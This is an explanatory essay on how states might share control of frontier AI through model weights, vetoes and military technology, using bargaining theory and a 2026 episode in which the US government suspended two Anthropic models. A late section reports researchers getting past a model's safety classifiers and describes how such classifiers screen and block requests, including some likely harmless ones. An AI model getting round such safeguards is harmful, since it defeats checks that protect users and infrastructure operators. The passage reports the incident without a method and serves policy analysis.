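# Sharing control of frontier AI: model weights, military capability and vetoes over deployment

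## What it means to share power rather than benefits

Sharing control of frontier AI means giving another party some of the power to run, alter or block the most capable AI models, rather than some of the money or services those models produce. Suppose two governments want the same model. One pays the company that built it for access. Its officials send requests over the internet to the company's computers, and the company can read the traffic, refuse certain requests or close the account. The other government receives a file containing the trained model. It can run the model on its own computers, retrain it and remove its refusals without dealing with the company again. Both governments may get the same answers at first, but in a dispute the company could cut off the first government's access and not the second's.

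### Models, weights and who holds them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can draft a contract, write software and answer questions about chemistry. The model is a neural network, a very large web of simple calculating units, and its weights are the numbers that set the strength of each connection between units. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a proposal for deciding which models to release openly, describes weights as the parameters that set how a model prioritises different aspects of its input. The file in the example holds the weights, and anyone with that file and enough suitable chips can run and modify the model.

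Training is the process that sets a model's weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that the main stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and that a leading system built from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Running the finished model, which engineers call inference, also takes chips each time someone uses it, and models that reason at length before answering need more of them. Someone who receives a copy of the weights therefore avoids the cost of training but still has to pay to run the model.

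Deployment means putting a model to use, either externally, for customers or the public, or internally, within the organisation that built it. A state worried about a rival's lead has to care about both, since a company can use a model in its own research before releasing it to customers.

Companies have most of the control over all this. Bengio and colleagues describe several levels of access to a model. At the lowest, outsiders have no access. At higher levels they can use the model through an application such as a chatbot, then through an API (a connection that lets their own software send requests to the model), and then they can also fine-tune it through the API, which means training it a little further for their own purposes. At the next level, the company publishes the weights for download. The company chooses the level, subject to the law of the state that hosts it.

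*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) defines frontier AI states as the countries that host the companies building the most advanced models, which in January 2025 it identified as mainly the United States and China. Host governments can influence these companies, for example through US controls on exporting advanced chips, but that does not give them ownership of the models. Before a leading state (the one ahead in frontier AI) can offer weights or a veto to a lagging state, it must obtain them from a company by contract, purchase or law. Whether the US government will ever do so is an open question. The companies may keep the gains, with the government receiving a share as tax revenue.

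### Justen's distinction

Michel Justen, who studied the question in 2024 during an AI governance fellowship, distinguished power-sharing from benefit-sharing. Benefit-sharing passes on gains from AI without much changing the balance of power between giver and receiver, while power-sharing changes that balance by significantly strengthening the receiver. His three examples of power-sharing are frontier model weights, offensive military technology, and veto authority over key decisions about developing and deploying frontier models.

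Most of his catalogue concerns benefits, which he sorts into four clusters. Financial and resource-based benefits include monetary aid, energy, infrastructure and disaster insurance. Frontier AI benefits include monitored access to advanced US systems. National security benefits cover protection in a conflict, counter-terrorism support and technology that favours defence, such as better protection against bioweapons. "Seats at the table" let foreign scientists or officials help evaluate models, join safety research or advise on ethics. The clusters overlap, as he admits, and a seat at the table can become power-sharing even if it is still called a seat at the table. Once it carries real decision-making weight, it is a control right, meaning a right to make or block decisions about a model's training, deployment, copying or use.

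Sharing benefits may be enough for modest requests, such as asking an ally to keep weaponised AI from spreading. Justen's case for also sharing power rests on a much larger request, in which the United States comes to see it as imperative that China halt its most advanced AI development. China would be giving up its own route to the technology in exchange for promises from the state that still had it. If the United States later kept everything for itself, China would have received little in return. This is a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side will later have both the power and the motive to break it. Justen adds that, with tensions high, China might see an interest in attacking US data centres before the US lead became decisive. He also thinks that sharing power could matter for its own sake, as a guard against dangerous concentrations of power.

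This is a thought experiment, not a report of any government's stated terms, and the size of the request does not settle the matter by itself. Dennis and colleagues reason that if a promise of shared gains is credible, a lagging state may do better by cutting its own AI investment and accepting those gains than by running a risky race. On that view, China's problem in the story is a lack of assurance, and a share of power is one way to provide it. But sharing power may be self-defeating. Dennis and colleagues point to models of AI competition by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, in which certain kinds of sharing could intensify a race. The shared technology narrows the gap and raises the laggard's chance of winning, which gives a state that would have stayed out a reason to compete. A leading state that gives away weights to stop a rival's programme therefore needs some reason to think the rival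 won't use them to resume it.

### Placing an offer on the scale

How much power an offer shares depends on how far it shifts the relative strength of the two sides, much more than on what it is called. Justen lists several ways a provider can adjust this. It can share a narrow model built for healthcare instead of a general one, a model one to three generations old, or a model that runs slowly and in few copies. It can also monitor use in real time or audit it occasionally. He counts unmonitored access to the best US models as sharing power.

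The shift in power also depends on what the recipient could get anyway. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a finding from the UK's AI Security Institute that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capabilities. Year-old weights from a closed model would probably add little in that field. A gift of weights gives the recipient only a lead over the free models, and that lead shrinks unless the provider keeps sending newer weights.

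Two further properties affect whether a recipient will believe the offer. The first is revocability, or how easily the provider can take back what it gave. A company can cut off API access at any time, while a government cannot readily recover money it has paid out. Published weights are the hardest to revoke. Bengio and colleagues note that hosting sites can remove a file, but motivated users can still get it from copies stored elsewhere. Weights sent privately to one state are similarly hard to revoke, because the provider cannot ensure that every copy is deleted.

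An offer is tangible if the recipient can tell that it has been delivered. Cash is clearly tangible, while a place under the US nuclear umbrella is less so because its worth shows only in a crisis. Justen argues that the provider needs more credibility when an offer is easy to revoke or hard to detect. Model weights are partly tangible, since the recipient can try the model on the day it arrives but can't tell from the file whether the provider has kept a better one back. A veto is even harder to verify, because its holder may have to use it to find out whether it works, and it offers no protection against an undisclosed training run.

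Money blurs the boundary between sharing benefits and sharing power, because a large enough sum buys chips, engineers and weapons. Justen treats financial investment as the standard case of benefit-sharing, but concedes that a very lucrative, irrevocable payment starts to look like power-sharing. Existing programmes are far smaller. Dennis and colleagues report that the US Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI pledged $100 million, about half of the $191 million they give for the computing power behind one Google model, Gemini Ultra. The Windfall Clause, a proposal under which AI companies promise in advance to donate part of their profits above a threshold, could transfer far more, since the threshold might be a tangible fraction of world output. Even then, the recipient would need a willing seller, and a state that export controls keep from buying advanced chips gets much less AI for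 its money.

The line between benefits and power is no clearer for military capability. Justen counts missile defence as a benefit and offensive weapons as power, but he also warns that improved missile defence could undermine long-standing deterrence. A state whose missiles can no longer get through has lost power to the state that blocks them, even if the system blocking them is called defensive.

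### Positive and negative control

Power over AI comes in two forms, which a recipient may want for different reasons. Positive control is the ability to use a capability without anyone else's consent, and negative control, or a veto, is the ability to stop others from using one.

A copy of the weights gives positive control and almost no negative control. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) illustrates the positive control with gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI released in August 2025. A government can run these models on classified networks cut off from the internet, with no relationship to OpenAI and no usage policy to negotiate, so it avoids the kind of conflict that the US government had with the developer Anthropic in 2026. But the government is independent of OpenAI only for those two models, and has no claim on their successors and no say over what OpenAI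 trains next.

By contrast, a veto lets its holder block a training run or a release but gives it no model of its own. If the leading state gets around the veto, the holder is left with only a grievance. The form of power a lagging state should want therefore depends on what it fears. If it fears that a supplier will cut it off, weights help but a veto does not. If it fears what the leading state's next model will be able to do, this year's weights are of little use unless they help it keep up. Offensive military technology gives the recipient positive control over a weapon, but it restrains the leading state only indirectly, by making the recipient more dangerous to attack or coerce.

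The amount of positive control a state has also depends on how much computing capacity it has to run the model. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) puts the US share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75%, China's at 15% and the EU's at 5%. Even if all three held identical weights and set aside the same fraction of their chips to run them, the United States could run five times as many copies as China and fifteen times as many as the EU.

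The following is a rough grading of nine offers by how revocable each is and what kind of control it gives. One offer, controlled deployment, means running a model on the recipient's secured chips so that nobody there can extract the weights or remove the safeguards.

| Offer | Can the provider take it back? | Control the recipient gains | What the recipient still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off cash payment | No | None over AI directly | Someone willing to sell it chips or access |
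| Yearly share of AI profits | Yes, by stopping payment | None | A way to check the accounts |
| Monitored access to a model | Yes, at any time | None; every use needs the provider's consent | Internet connection, trained staff |
| Cloud computing time | Yes, at any time | None that outlasts the access | Data, training methods, skilled staff |
| Advisory seat | Yes | None; information and a voice | Experts who can judge what they hear |
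| Veto over training or deployment | Depends on what enforces it | Negative | Early notice of decisions; a model of its own, if it wants one |
| Offensive military technology | Equipment no, support and upgrades yes | Positive, over the weapon | Operators, spare parts, upgrades |
| Controlled deployment | In part, depending on the locks | Positive, within the limits of the locks | Electricity, staff, updates, trust in the chips |
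| Unmonitored frontier weights | No | Positive, over that model | Chips, electricity, staff, updates |

The terms of a particular deal could change any of these. A cash payment in instalments is revocable until the last one clears, and a veto written into a treaty differs greatly from one that rests on a cryptographic key. In practice, the last column matters as much as the others, because a state that receives weights but relies on the provider for chips and newer models remains more dependent than the third column suggests.

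### The wider idea of benefit-sharing

Much of the literature uses "benefit sharing" more broadly than Justen does. Dennis and colleagues, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), define it as efforts to support and speed up international access to AI's economic or broader societal benefits. They sort the options by stage of production. A provider can share the resources that go into AI (computing power, technical talent, data, knowledge of training methods), access to finished systems, or the financial proceeds. The resources depend on one another. For example, a large stock of chips is of little use to a country without the engineers to use it. Access saves the recipient the cost of developing a model, and money is the most flexible because it can be spent on anything.

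These categories don't follow Justen's distinction. Chips and downloadable weights both count as benefit-sharing here, but enough chips or a good enough model could shift the balance of power. A veto fits none of the three categories, although Dennis and colleagues separately urge that poorer countries have a place in decisions about AI governance.

The GovAI work explains the breadth of benefit sharing by the different motives behind it. Some advocates want faster growth and development in low- and middle-income countries, for which cheap access or cash may be enough. Frontier states may want partners, markets, or wider adherence to safety standards. Others want technological self-determination, a nation's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technology without undue outside influence, which is effectively a demand for power. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*,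 a short summary of the GovAI work, Clare, Manning and Dennis acknowledge that sharing financial proceeds may not meet that demand. They also observe that a frontier state with geopolitical aims may welcome the dependence that a recipient seeking self-determination is trying to avoid.

*The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) argues that "sharing" may mirror dependency and, on its current course, is likely to reinforce the concentration of power in the United States and China. Its evidence is mostly analogy. Poorer countries have supplied genetic resources for medical research but usually gone without the resulting products, and space exploration "for all humankind" has left them behind. These analogies cannot show that every AI deal will end the same way, but they do expose a gap in any test that looks only at what is handed over. Such a test counts monitored access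 as a benefit, not a share of power, because it barely strengthens the recipient. But if the recipient closes its own AI programme to get that access, the bargain as a whole moves power towards the provider.

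## Why a promise of future benefits may not be believed

A state that closes its AI programme in return for later payments needs reason to think the payments will still arrive once it can no longer restart the programme. The provider may be sincere when it makes the promise, but in ten years keeping it will be expensive, and the provider may face no penalty for breaking it.

### Bargains under shifting power

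The standard account of this problem comes from the study of war. War destroys things that the two sides could have divided, so both would nearly always prefer some settlement to fighting, and a theory of war has to explain why they fail to reach one. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives two main reasons why rational states might fail. The first is private information. Each side knows its own strength and resolve better than its rival does, and can gain by exaggerating or hiding them. The second is the commitment problem, which is common between states because no authority above them can enforce a settlement.

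Fearon's model of preventive war has a rising state and a declining state that divide something of value in one period after another. In each period the rising state makes a demand, and the declining state either accepts it or fights. Once the rising state has grown stronger, it will demand as much as it can without provoking a fight, and it cannot bind itself beforehand to ask for less. The declining state is therefore choosing between a war now, at fairly good odds, and a long peace on bad terms. Even if the rising state concedes everything in the first period, that may not make up for all the later ones. The declining state attacks if

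δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning a war now and later, c is the declining state's cost of war, and δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight that both states give to the next period relative to this one. Take δ = 0.9, p₁ = 0.6 and a one-off cost of 0.1, against a prize that pays 1 in every period. If the rising state's chance of winning is about to creep up to 0.66, the declining state keeps the peace. If it is about to jump to 0.95, the declining state attacks.

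The result doesn't depend on greed or misjudgement. In the model, the two states understand each other's motives, agree about which is stronger and want to avoid the costs of war. The declining state fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, and it need not expect an invasion. A leading state that sincerely says it has no plans to attack may therefore not address the lagging state's worry.

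Robert Powell generalised the argument in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). The side that expects to grow stronger has to offer the side that is strong today enough to keep it from fighting. It can hand over everything there is to divide now, but it has to promise the rest from future benefits, and the other side won't believe that it will settle for less than it will then be able to take by force. Bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what the two sides save by not fighting.

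In his version of the preventive-war case, war destroys a fraction d of the prize, and waiting increases the rising state's chance of winning by Δ. If both states are patient, the declining state fights when Δ(1 − d) > d. So if war would destroy a tenth of the prize, the declining state fights when the shift is larger than about 11 percentage points. If war would destroy half, no shift is large enough, because a probability can't rise by more than 1.

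### A worked bargain

An example with invented numbers applies this to an offer of shared benefits. Suppose the prize, all the wealth, security and influence that advanced AI will bring, is worth 1. The lagging state can act now, perhaps by attacking the leader's programme, and win the prize with probability 0.4. If each side would lose 0.1 in the fight, the lagging state expects 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 and the leader expects 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. The fight would waste 0.2 in total, so any division that gives the lagging state between 0.3 and 0.5 leaves neither side worse off than fighting would.

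Suppose the leader promises the lagging state half the gains after its breakthrough. Half is better than 0.3, so the lagging state would accept if it believed the promise. But after the breakthrough, the lagging state would have only a 0.05 chance of winning a fight, and fighting would still reduce its payoff by 0.1. Its expected payoff from fighting would be −0.05, which is worse than accepting nothing, so the leader could keep the whole prize without provoking a response. The lagging state therefore has no reason to believe a promise of half, or even nine-tenths, and acts now.

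There are two ways to rescue the deal. The leader can grant a control right that keeps the lagging state's later chance at some higher value, q. It can also hand over a share of the prize, t, before the breakthrough, in a form that it cannot take back. That leaves 1 − t to argue over afterwards. The lagging state could then threaten a fight worth q(1 − t) − 0.1 to it, and the leader would concede at least that much to avoid one. The lagging state accepts if

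t + q(1 − t) − 0.1 ≥ 0.3

With no transfer, q must be at least 0.4, so the control right has to preserve all of the lagging state's present strength. If the transfer t is 0.1, q can fall to about 0.33, and if t is 0.2, to 0.25. Once t reaches 0.3, the lagging state has as much as it could expect from acting and needs no control right.

Money paid up front can therefore substitute for power. But most of the benefits don't exist yet. A leader can't pay out the profits of a model that nobody has built, so it has to promise whatever it can't pay in advance.

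The model is crude. It assumes that a fight settles everything for good, but an attack on data centres would more probably delay the leader than give the attacker the prize. It includes only two states, both of which know the odds, and leaves out the danger that one of them loses control of its AI. It also takes q as given, when much of the practical difficulty is finding a right that really produces a given q. A veto that fails in a crisis leaves the lagging state at 0.05. Whether the leader would agree to a q of 0.4 depends on its incentives, which the inequality doesn't describe.

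### Treaties after a decisive advantage

Ordinary treaties survive many shifts in power because when a state breaks one, its trading partners retaliate, its allies become wary, and its next treaty is harder to get. The worry is that AI could give one state a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it could break its agreements without suffering such consequences.

Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes one route to such a lead in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. (ASI, or artificial superintelligence, is AI that exceeds human ability in every strategically important field.) Once a developer has automated AI research, a small lead could grow quickly, and its government could turn that lead into an economic, then industrial and finally military advantage. Delaney finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could say or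 do beforehand that would bind it afterwards, since the usual forms of international pressure would no longer work.

When partners deal with each other repeatedly, the threat of retaliation often keeps them honest even where no court can, but it fails here too. Fearon compares the situation to two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a duel but would most like to shoot the other in the back. A dead gunslinger cannot retaliate, and similarly, a state that has ceased to count as a serious power cannot later punish a broken treaty.

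Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, considered how the United States might still make a promise of restraint believable. They found that the shift in power weakens most of the familiar methods. A public pledge puts the government's reputation at stake, but American voters may not care about a broken promise to a rival, and foreign governments may have lost the means to punish it. Spending money now to show good faith would not distinguish a restrained government from an aggressive one, because the aggressive one would gain even more from being left alone until it was dominant and so would willingly spend the same amount.

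They are more hopeful about escrow, in which the United States would deposit assets and lose them if it broke its promise. This would change its later incentives, but the deposit would have to outweigh the gains from dominance, and an AI-driven boom could make a sum that seems large today too small to deter it.

Patell and Guest add that motives can change, a problem Fearon's model leaves out. A lagging state might trust the present US government but distrust its successor, or distrust what the same officials will want once they are used to overwhelming power. In the hardest case, where everyone is certain that the United States alone will get these capabilities, they think credibility may be achievable only by combining many policy measures with technical breakthroughs.

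### Sabotage as the alternative

In the worked bargain, what the lagging state would accept depends on what it could get by acting now. The best-known account of what acting might involve is *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025). They argue that states will act to stop a rival that is racing towards a monopoly on power. A government could begin with espionage and then have insiders or hackers covertly degrade a training run. If that failed, it could openly launch a cyberattack on a data centre's cooling or power supply, and then escalate to missile strikes and to threats against targets unrelated to AI. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and think it is the default between AI powers, with no treaty needed to create it.

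The precedents cited for such an attack are suggestive but don't show that a state would carry one out. Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the US government seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Neither attack happened, and both countries became nuclear powers. In both cases the stronger state would have been striking a weaker one that was catching up, whereas a lagging state that attacked American data centres would be striking a stronger country that already had nuclear weapons.

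The record of preventive war in general is similarly mixed. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war, but is more cautious about 1914 himself. German leaders feared Russia's growing power enough to run serious risks, though they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. Fearon thinks this fear of decline made war more likely in combination with other causes, but doubts that it was enough by itself.

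Delaney tested the sabotage argument by splitting it into three claims, with China as the lagging state:

- China will expect to be almost totally disempowered if the United States alone develops superintelligence. He gives this about 70%.
- If so, China will take action that delays US AI development by at least six months. He gives this about 60%.
- If so, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. He gives this about 60% as well.

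Multiplied together, these probabilities come to about 25%. The first two claims matter most for a bargain over shared control, because they determine whether China has a serious alternative to accepting a promise. Their combined probability is 42%. These are one analyst's judgements, and he acknowledges that the claims aren't fully independent, because China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to hit back hard. His main reasons for doubt are this fear of escalation, the lack of any clear red line, and the present norm against bombing civilian data centres. He also thinks small acts of sabotage could show where the red lines are before anyone fires a missile.

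Powell's inequality suggests a further weakness. Sabotage looks attractive when it destroys little, but the forms that destroy little mostly just delay a programme, and the forms that could stop one outright carry the greatest risk of a nuclear war that would destroy more than the prize was worth. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think that an adversary might still judge that it could keep a limited attack within a limited war. The less confident it is of this, the less the leader needs to offer. If the lagging state expected to lose 0.3 by acting now, instead of 0.1, acting would be worth only 0.1 to it, and an advance payment of 0.1 would be enough to dissuade it. If it expected to lose 0.4 or more, it would have no credible threat and would have to take whatever the leader chose to give.

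### Whether a lead becomes dominance

This argument assumes that the leader's breakthrough cuts the lagging state's chances from 0.4 to about 0.05, which may not happen if progress is gradual. Katzke and Futerman grant for the sake of argument that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, but contend that racing for it would still be a mistake. They think it could bring that advantage only through an extremely rapid or discontinuous leap in military capability, because gradual improvement would let other states build their own systems and keep relative parity. Delaney similarly sees no threshold at which a one-week lead brings supremacy. China might stay close behind by copying quickly or stealing weights, although its smaller stock of chips could hold it back even if it had the same models.

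If the gap stays small, the lagging state can still enforce a bargain, and the commitment problem mostly goes away. But the gap can keep widening even when progress is gradual. In later work by Fearon that Powell describes, two states bargain over land that makes its owner stronger. As long as strength changes smoothly with the amount of land, they never fight, but the weaker state's share shrinks. The other state keeps asking for a little more, each time just enough to leave the weaker state indifferent between giving way and going to war.

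A lagging state could lose ground in AI in the same way, with no single new model being a large enough step to justify sabotage. Delaney calls this "salami-slicing" when the leading state does it deliberately. Gradual progress makes an attack less likely, but it doesn't make a promise of payment in ten years any more believable than when progress is sudden.

Nuclear weapons are another obstacle to dominance. Delaney points out that a state can disconnect its nuclear command systems from outside networks, and that even an exotic AI-designed attack on its launchers would probably leave it dozens of warheads to fire back. Patell and Guest, citing several critics, say that a state seeking a decisive advantage would have to keep the expected harm from retaliation below disastrous levels, which requires many demanding technical conditions to hold at once. They think it is far from clear that such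 an advantage is possible.

Nuclear weapons protect a state's survival much better than they protect its income. China can credibly threaten nuclear retaliation for an invasion, but not for a missed payment. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish a complete monopoly on power from "subnuclear dominance", in which a state can subdue its rivals without disturbing nuclear deterrence, for example with a cyberweapon that could suddenly wreck their infrastructure. Subnuclear dominance would be enough to make a benefit-sharing agreement unenforceable. A lagging state with neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally is in an even weaker position.

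The lagging state's beliefs matter as much as the facts. Patell and Guest note that this state may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get one, or that Washington would use it to destroy a rival, and that each doubt makes a promise of restraint easier to accept. In the worked bargain, suppose the leader would pay the promised half unless its lead became decisive, and the lagging state puts the chance of a decisive lead at r. Waiting is then worth 0.5(1 − r), which is more than 0.3 if r is below 0.4. A government that thinks dominance unlikely might therefore accept a promise of money without asking for a share of power.

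However, the leader can't lower r just by denying that it is close to dominance, because a state that was close would have every reason to deny it. Foreign governments may also overestimate the state power behind a company's work. Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese military writers who treated the capabilities of Google DeepMind, whose system beat the best human players of the board game Go, as an extension of American power.

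Finally, a dominant state might have reasons to keep its word. Delaney distinguishes an advantage that lets the United States prevail from one that lets it prevail with negligible losses. If it had only the first kind, a confrontation could still divert resources from rapid growth at home, sacrifice trade and put some US cities at risk. Avoiding these losses could make it sensible to keep paying a small sum. It would be a much weaker reason to keep a promise of half the gains, because defaulting would save an enormous amount.

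### Bargaining over power itself

If the shift in power ruins the bargain, the two sides could bargain over the shift itself. Fearon briefly suggests that when states can reliably transfer the sources of military power, a rising state may gain by giving some away or limiting its own, because that may save it from attack. He sees an example in the old diplomatic practice of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too.

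*Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011) formalizes this idea. In its basic model, two states divide a territory over two periods, along with the resources that determine who would win a war. The paper proves that every equilibrium is then peaceful, however large or fast the shift in power would otherwise have been. The rising state can give up resources now, which reduces what it can demand later, so the other state doesn't have to rely on a promise.

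This is probably the best theoretical argument for sharing power rather than benefits, but it depends on the resources being easy to divide. In the model, the states can split them in any proportion, and the chance of winning changes smoothly with each side's share. Chips fit that description tolerably well, but model weights don't, because half a file is useless and a full copy may give the recipient more than the leader meant to concede. Chadefaux shows that third parties, domestic politics and the problem of exchanging one kind of asset for another can make such negotiations too difficult, and war then becomes possible again.

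He also gives historical examples of states bargaining over power. The superpowers ended the Cuban missile crisis by negotiating over the missiles themselves, and in 2002 India and Pakistan pulled troops back from their border. On 30 July 1914 the French prime minister, René Viviani, ordered French forces to withdraw ten kilometres along the whole frontier with Germany, but Germany declared war four days later. The examples show that states do make such concessions, but not how often the concessions are enough.

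Conceding power can also create a new commitment problem, because the recipient may be unable to promise credibly that it won't use that power to demand more. In 1939 Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to protect Leningrad. Fearon suggests that the Finns refused largely because they couldn't trust him not to use the islands to press for more. A leading state asked for model weights or weapons faces the same problem, since anything strong enough to protect the lagging state may also help it demand more.

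### Votes and armies as guarantees

Similar bargains take place inside countries. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson used this reasoning to explain why ruling elites extended the vote. An elite that faces a revolt can promise to redistribute wealth, but the crowds know it can reverse the policy once they have gone home. Giving poorer citizens the vote lets them influence tax and spending after the threat has passed. Chadefaux groups this with North and Weingast's work on representative parliaments as cases where a transfer of political power solved a commitment problem. Powell shows that the same mechanism drives Acemoglu and Robinson's model and the models of preventive war.

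The parallel supports the idea that a right to take part in decisions can be worth more than a promise of more money. It doesn't show that such a right is permanent. Acemoglu and Robinson's work also covers coups, through which an elite can take power back at some loss to itself. The vote helps because withdrawing it is harder than cancelling a transfer. This is partly because voters are numerous, live in the country and can strike or riot. A foreign government with a right to vote on another country's AI projects has no comparable population inside that country to resist if the right is withdrawn.

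Civil wars are a closer comparison. Rebels who disarm under a peace deal are in much the same position as a state that closes its AI programme. They give up their means of enforcing the deal and then depend on a government that has just become stronger. Powell reports Fearon's observation that after a few years of fighting both sides usually know each other's strength and tactics well, so misjudgement is a poor explanation for long wars. Of 123 civil wars that started between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten.

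Sharing power seems to help end civil wars. Chadefaux cites Barbara Walter (2002) and Matthew Hoddie and Caroline Hartzell (2003) for the finding that peace is more likely to last when an agreement shares or divides military power among the former enemies. He also cites Hartzell's earlier argument that institutional guarantees can reassure them while a single central state takes over from the rival forces.

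This evidence is useful, but more cases of the same kind wouldn't remove its limits. Nobody assigns peace terms at random, so factions that agree to share an army may already be tired of fighting or trust each other a little, and their peace might have lasted even on other terms. Civil wars also take place within one country, where foreign peacekeepers can sometimes stand between the parties, but no outside force could do that for the United States and China.

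The kind of power also matters. A former rebel commander who still has his own brigade can use it after the government breaks the agreement, but a foreign official whose veto exists only in a written agreement has no comparable way to respond.

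## Access that the provider can withdraw

A government with hosted access, where the model stays on the provider's computers, has even less protection than the holder of a written veto. It can use the model only as long as both the provider and the provider's government allow it. In June 2026 the US government withdrew that permission in a single day for all foreign users of two Anthropic models, including allies.

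### What happens to a request

When a request reaches the provider's servers, the provider checks the account, logs the request and may screen it before the model answers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes this screening for Claude Fable 5, a general-purpose model released on 9 June 2026. Smaller AI systems called classifiers scan the exchange as it happens for harmful cybersecurity work. If they find any, they stop Fable 5 from answering, the user gets a notice, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, handles the request instead. Anthropic also analyses past traffic for patterns of misuse, and a provider that finds such a pattern can restrict or close the account.

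Most of the settings Justen listed appear somewhere in this service. When a request falls back to Opus 4.8, a model from an older generation answers it. Breadth varies too. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and which Anthropic released only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. The same weights are thus available as a powerful tool for finding software flaws and as a general assistant that refuses much of that work. Anthropic also limited the volume. When Fable 5 returned in July, many subscribers could use only half of their weekly limit on it, and after a week they needed separate credits. A provider could also slow the answers down.

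The provider also controls monitoring. Anthropic explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it kept Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards. For a foreign government, such a record is itself a drawback. If a power company asks a hosted model to search its control software for flaws, both the software and the list of flaws pass through another country's servers.

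A recipient can see when a model refuses a request but can do little about it. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and it widened this safety margin for Fable 5. During its June negotiations with the US government, it added a classifier that flagged still more routine coding. The company and the government decided that trade-off between themselves, and customers abroad had to accept the result. A recipient would find it harder to detect a provider secretly serving a slower or weaker model, although it could send the same test questions every week and compare the answers.

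### The directive of 12 June

Before the directive, Anthropic had given organisations in more than 15 countries access to Mythos, according to The Straits Times' *G-7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models*. They included health, communications, power and water bodies, which used the model to scan their own systems for weaknesses. Anthropic itself chose the members of this programme, Project Glasswing.

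Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reconstructs what happened next. On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies also called. Officials spent hours early on Friday trying and failing to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government then telephoned at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without giving details of the threat. The written directive arrived at 5.21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

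The directive barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed online.

Allies tried to negotiate. Downing Street lobbied for an exemption, but City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reported one source's view that there was "zero chance" of special treatment for Britain. At the G7 summit in Evian, France, on 15 June, representatives of several countries discussed wider access with US officials, mainly the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. They discussed admitting "trusted partners", which might be countries or companies. Lutnick used the same phrase in a letter to Anthropic on 26 June, but the partners he readmitted to Mythos 5 were US organisations. Axios'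 *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

On 30 June, 18 days after the directive, the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Lutnick wrote that the department could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic had committed to detect and address security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. A customer in Paris could therefore lose access because of a dispute between Anthropic and Washington.

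### Washington's reasons and the allies' objections

The administration had a serious security argument. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that Lutnick, in a letter seen by Reuters, cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people, and it expects that someone will eventually find a jailbreak that unlocks a wide range of these abilities. If the safeguards are all that separate Fable 5 from Mythos 5, a government has reason to act quickly on a report that they have failed. Officials also blamed the company's response. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness"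 and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access.

The published evidence for this emergency is weaker. Anthropic tested the technique in Amazon's report and found that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Fable 5 had demonstrated an attack on one of them, and every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but it had some outside support. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and had seen the Amazon report, thought the government's response was "way out of line" with the findings, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter backing the company. The government never published its assessment. Its case may be stronger than it appears from the public evidence, but an ally deciding how far to rely on American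 models can't check.

The allies objected mainly to their dependence on the United States. They had lost a defensive tool over a dispute between an American company and its government, and some European lawmakers called Washington's power to do this a "kill switch". Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticised the controls as volatile and argued that they undercut global safety and governance. Volatility is a separate problem from strictness, because a hospital or a bank can plan around a strict rule that stays the same.

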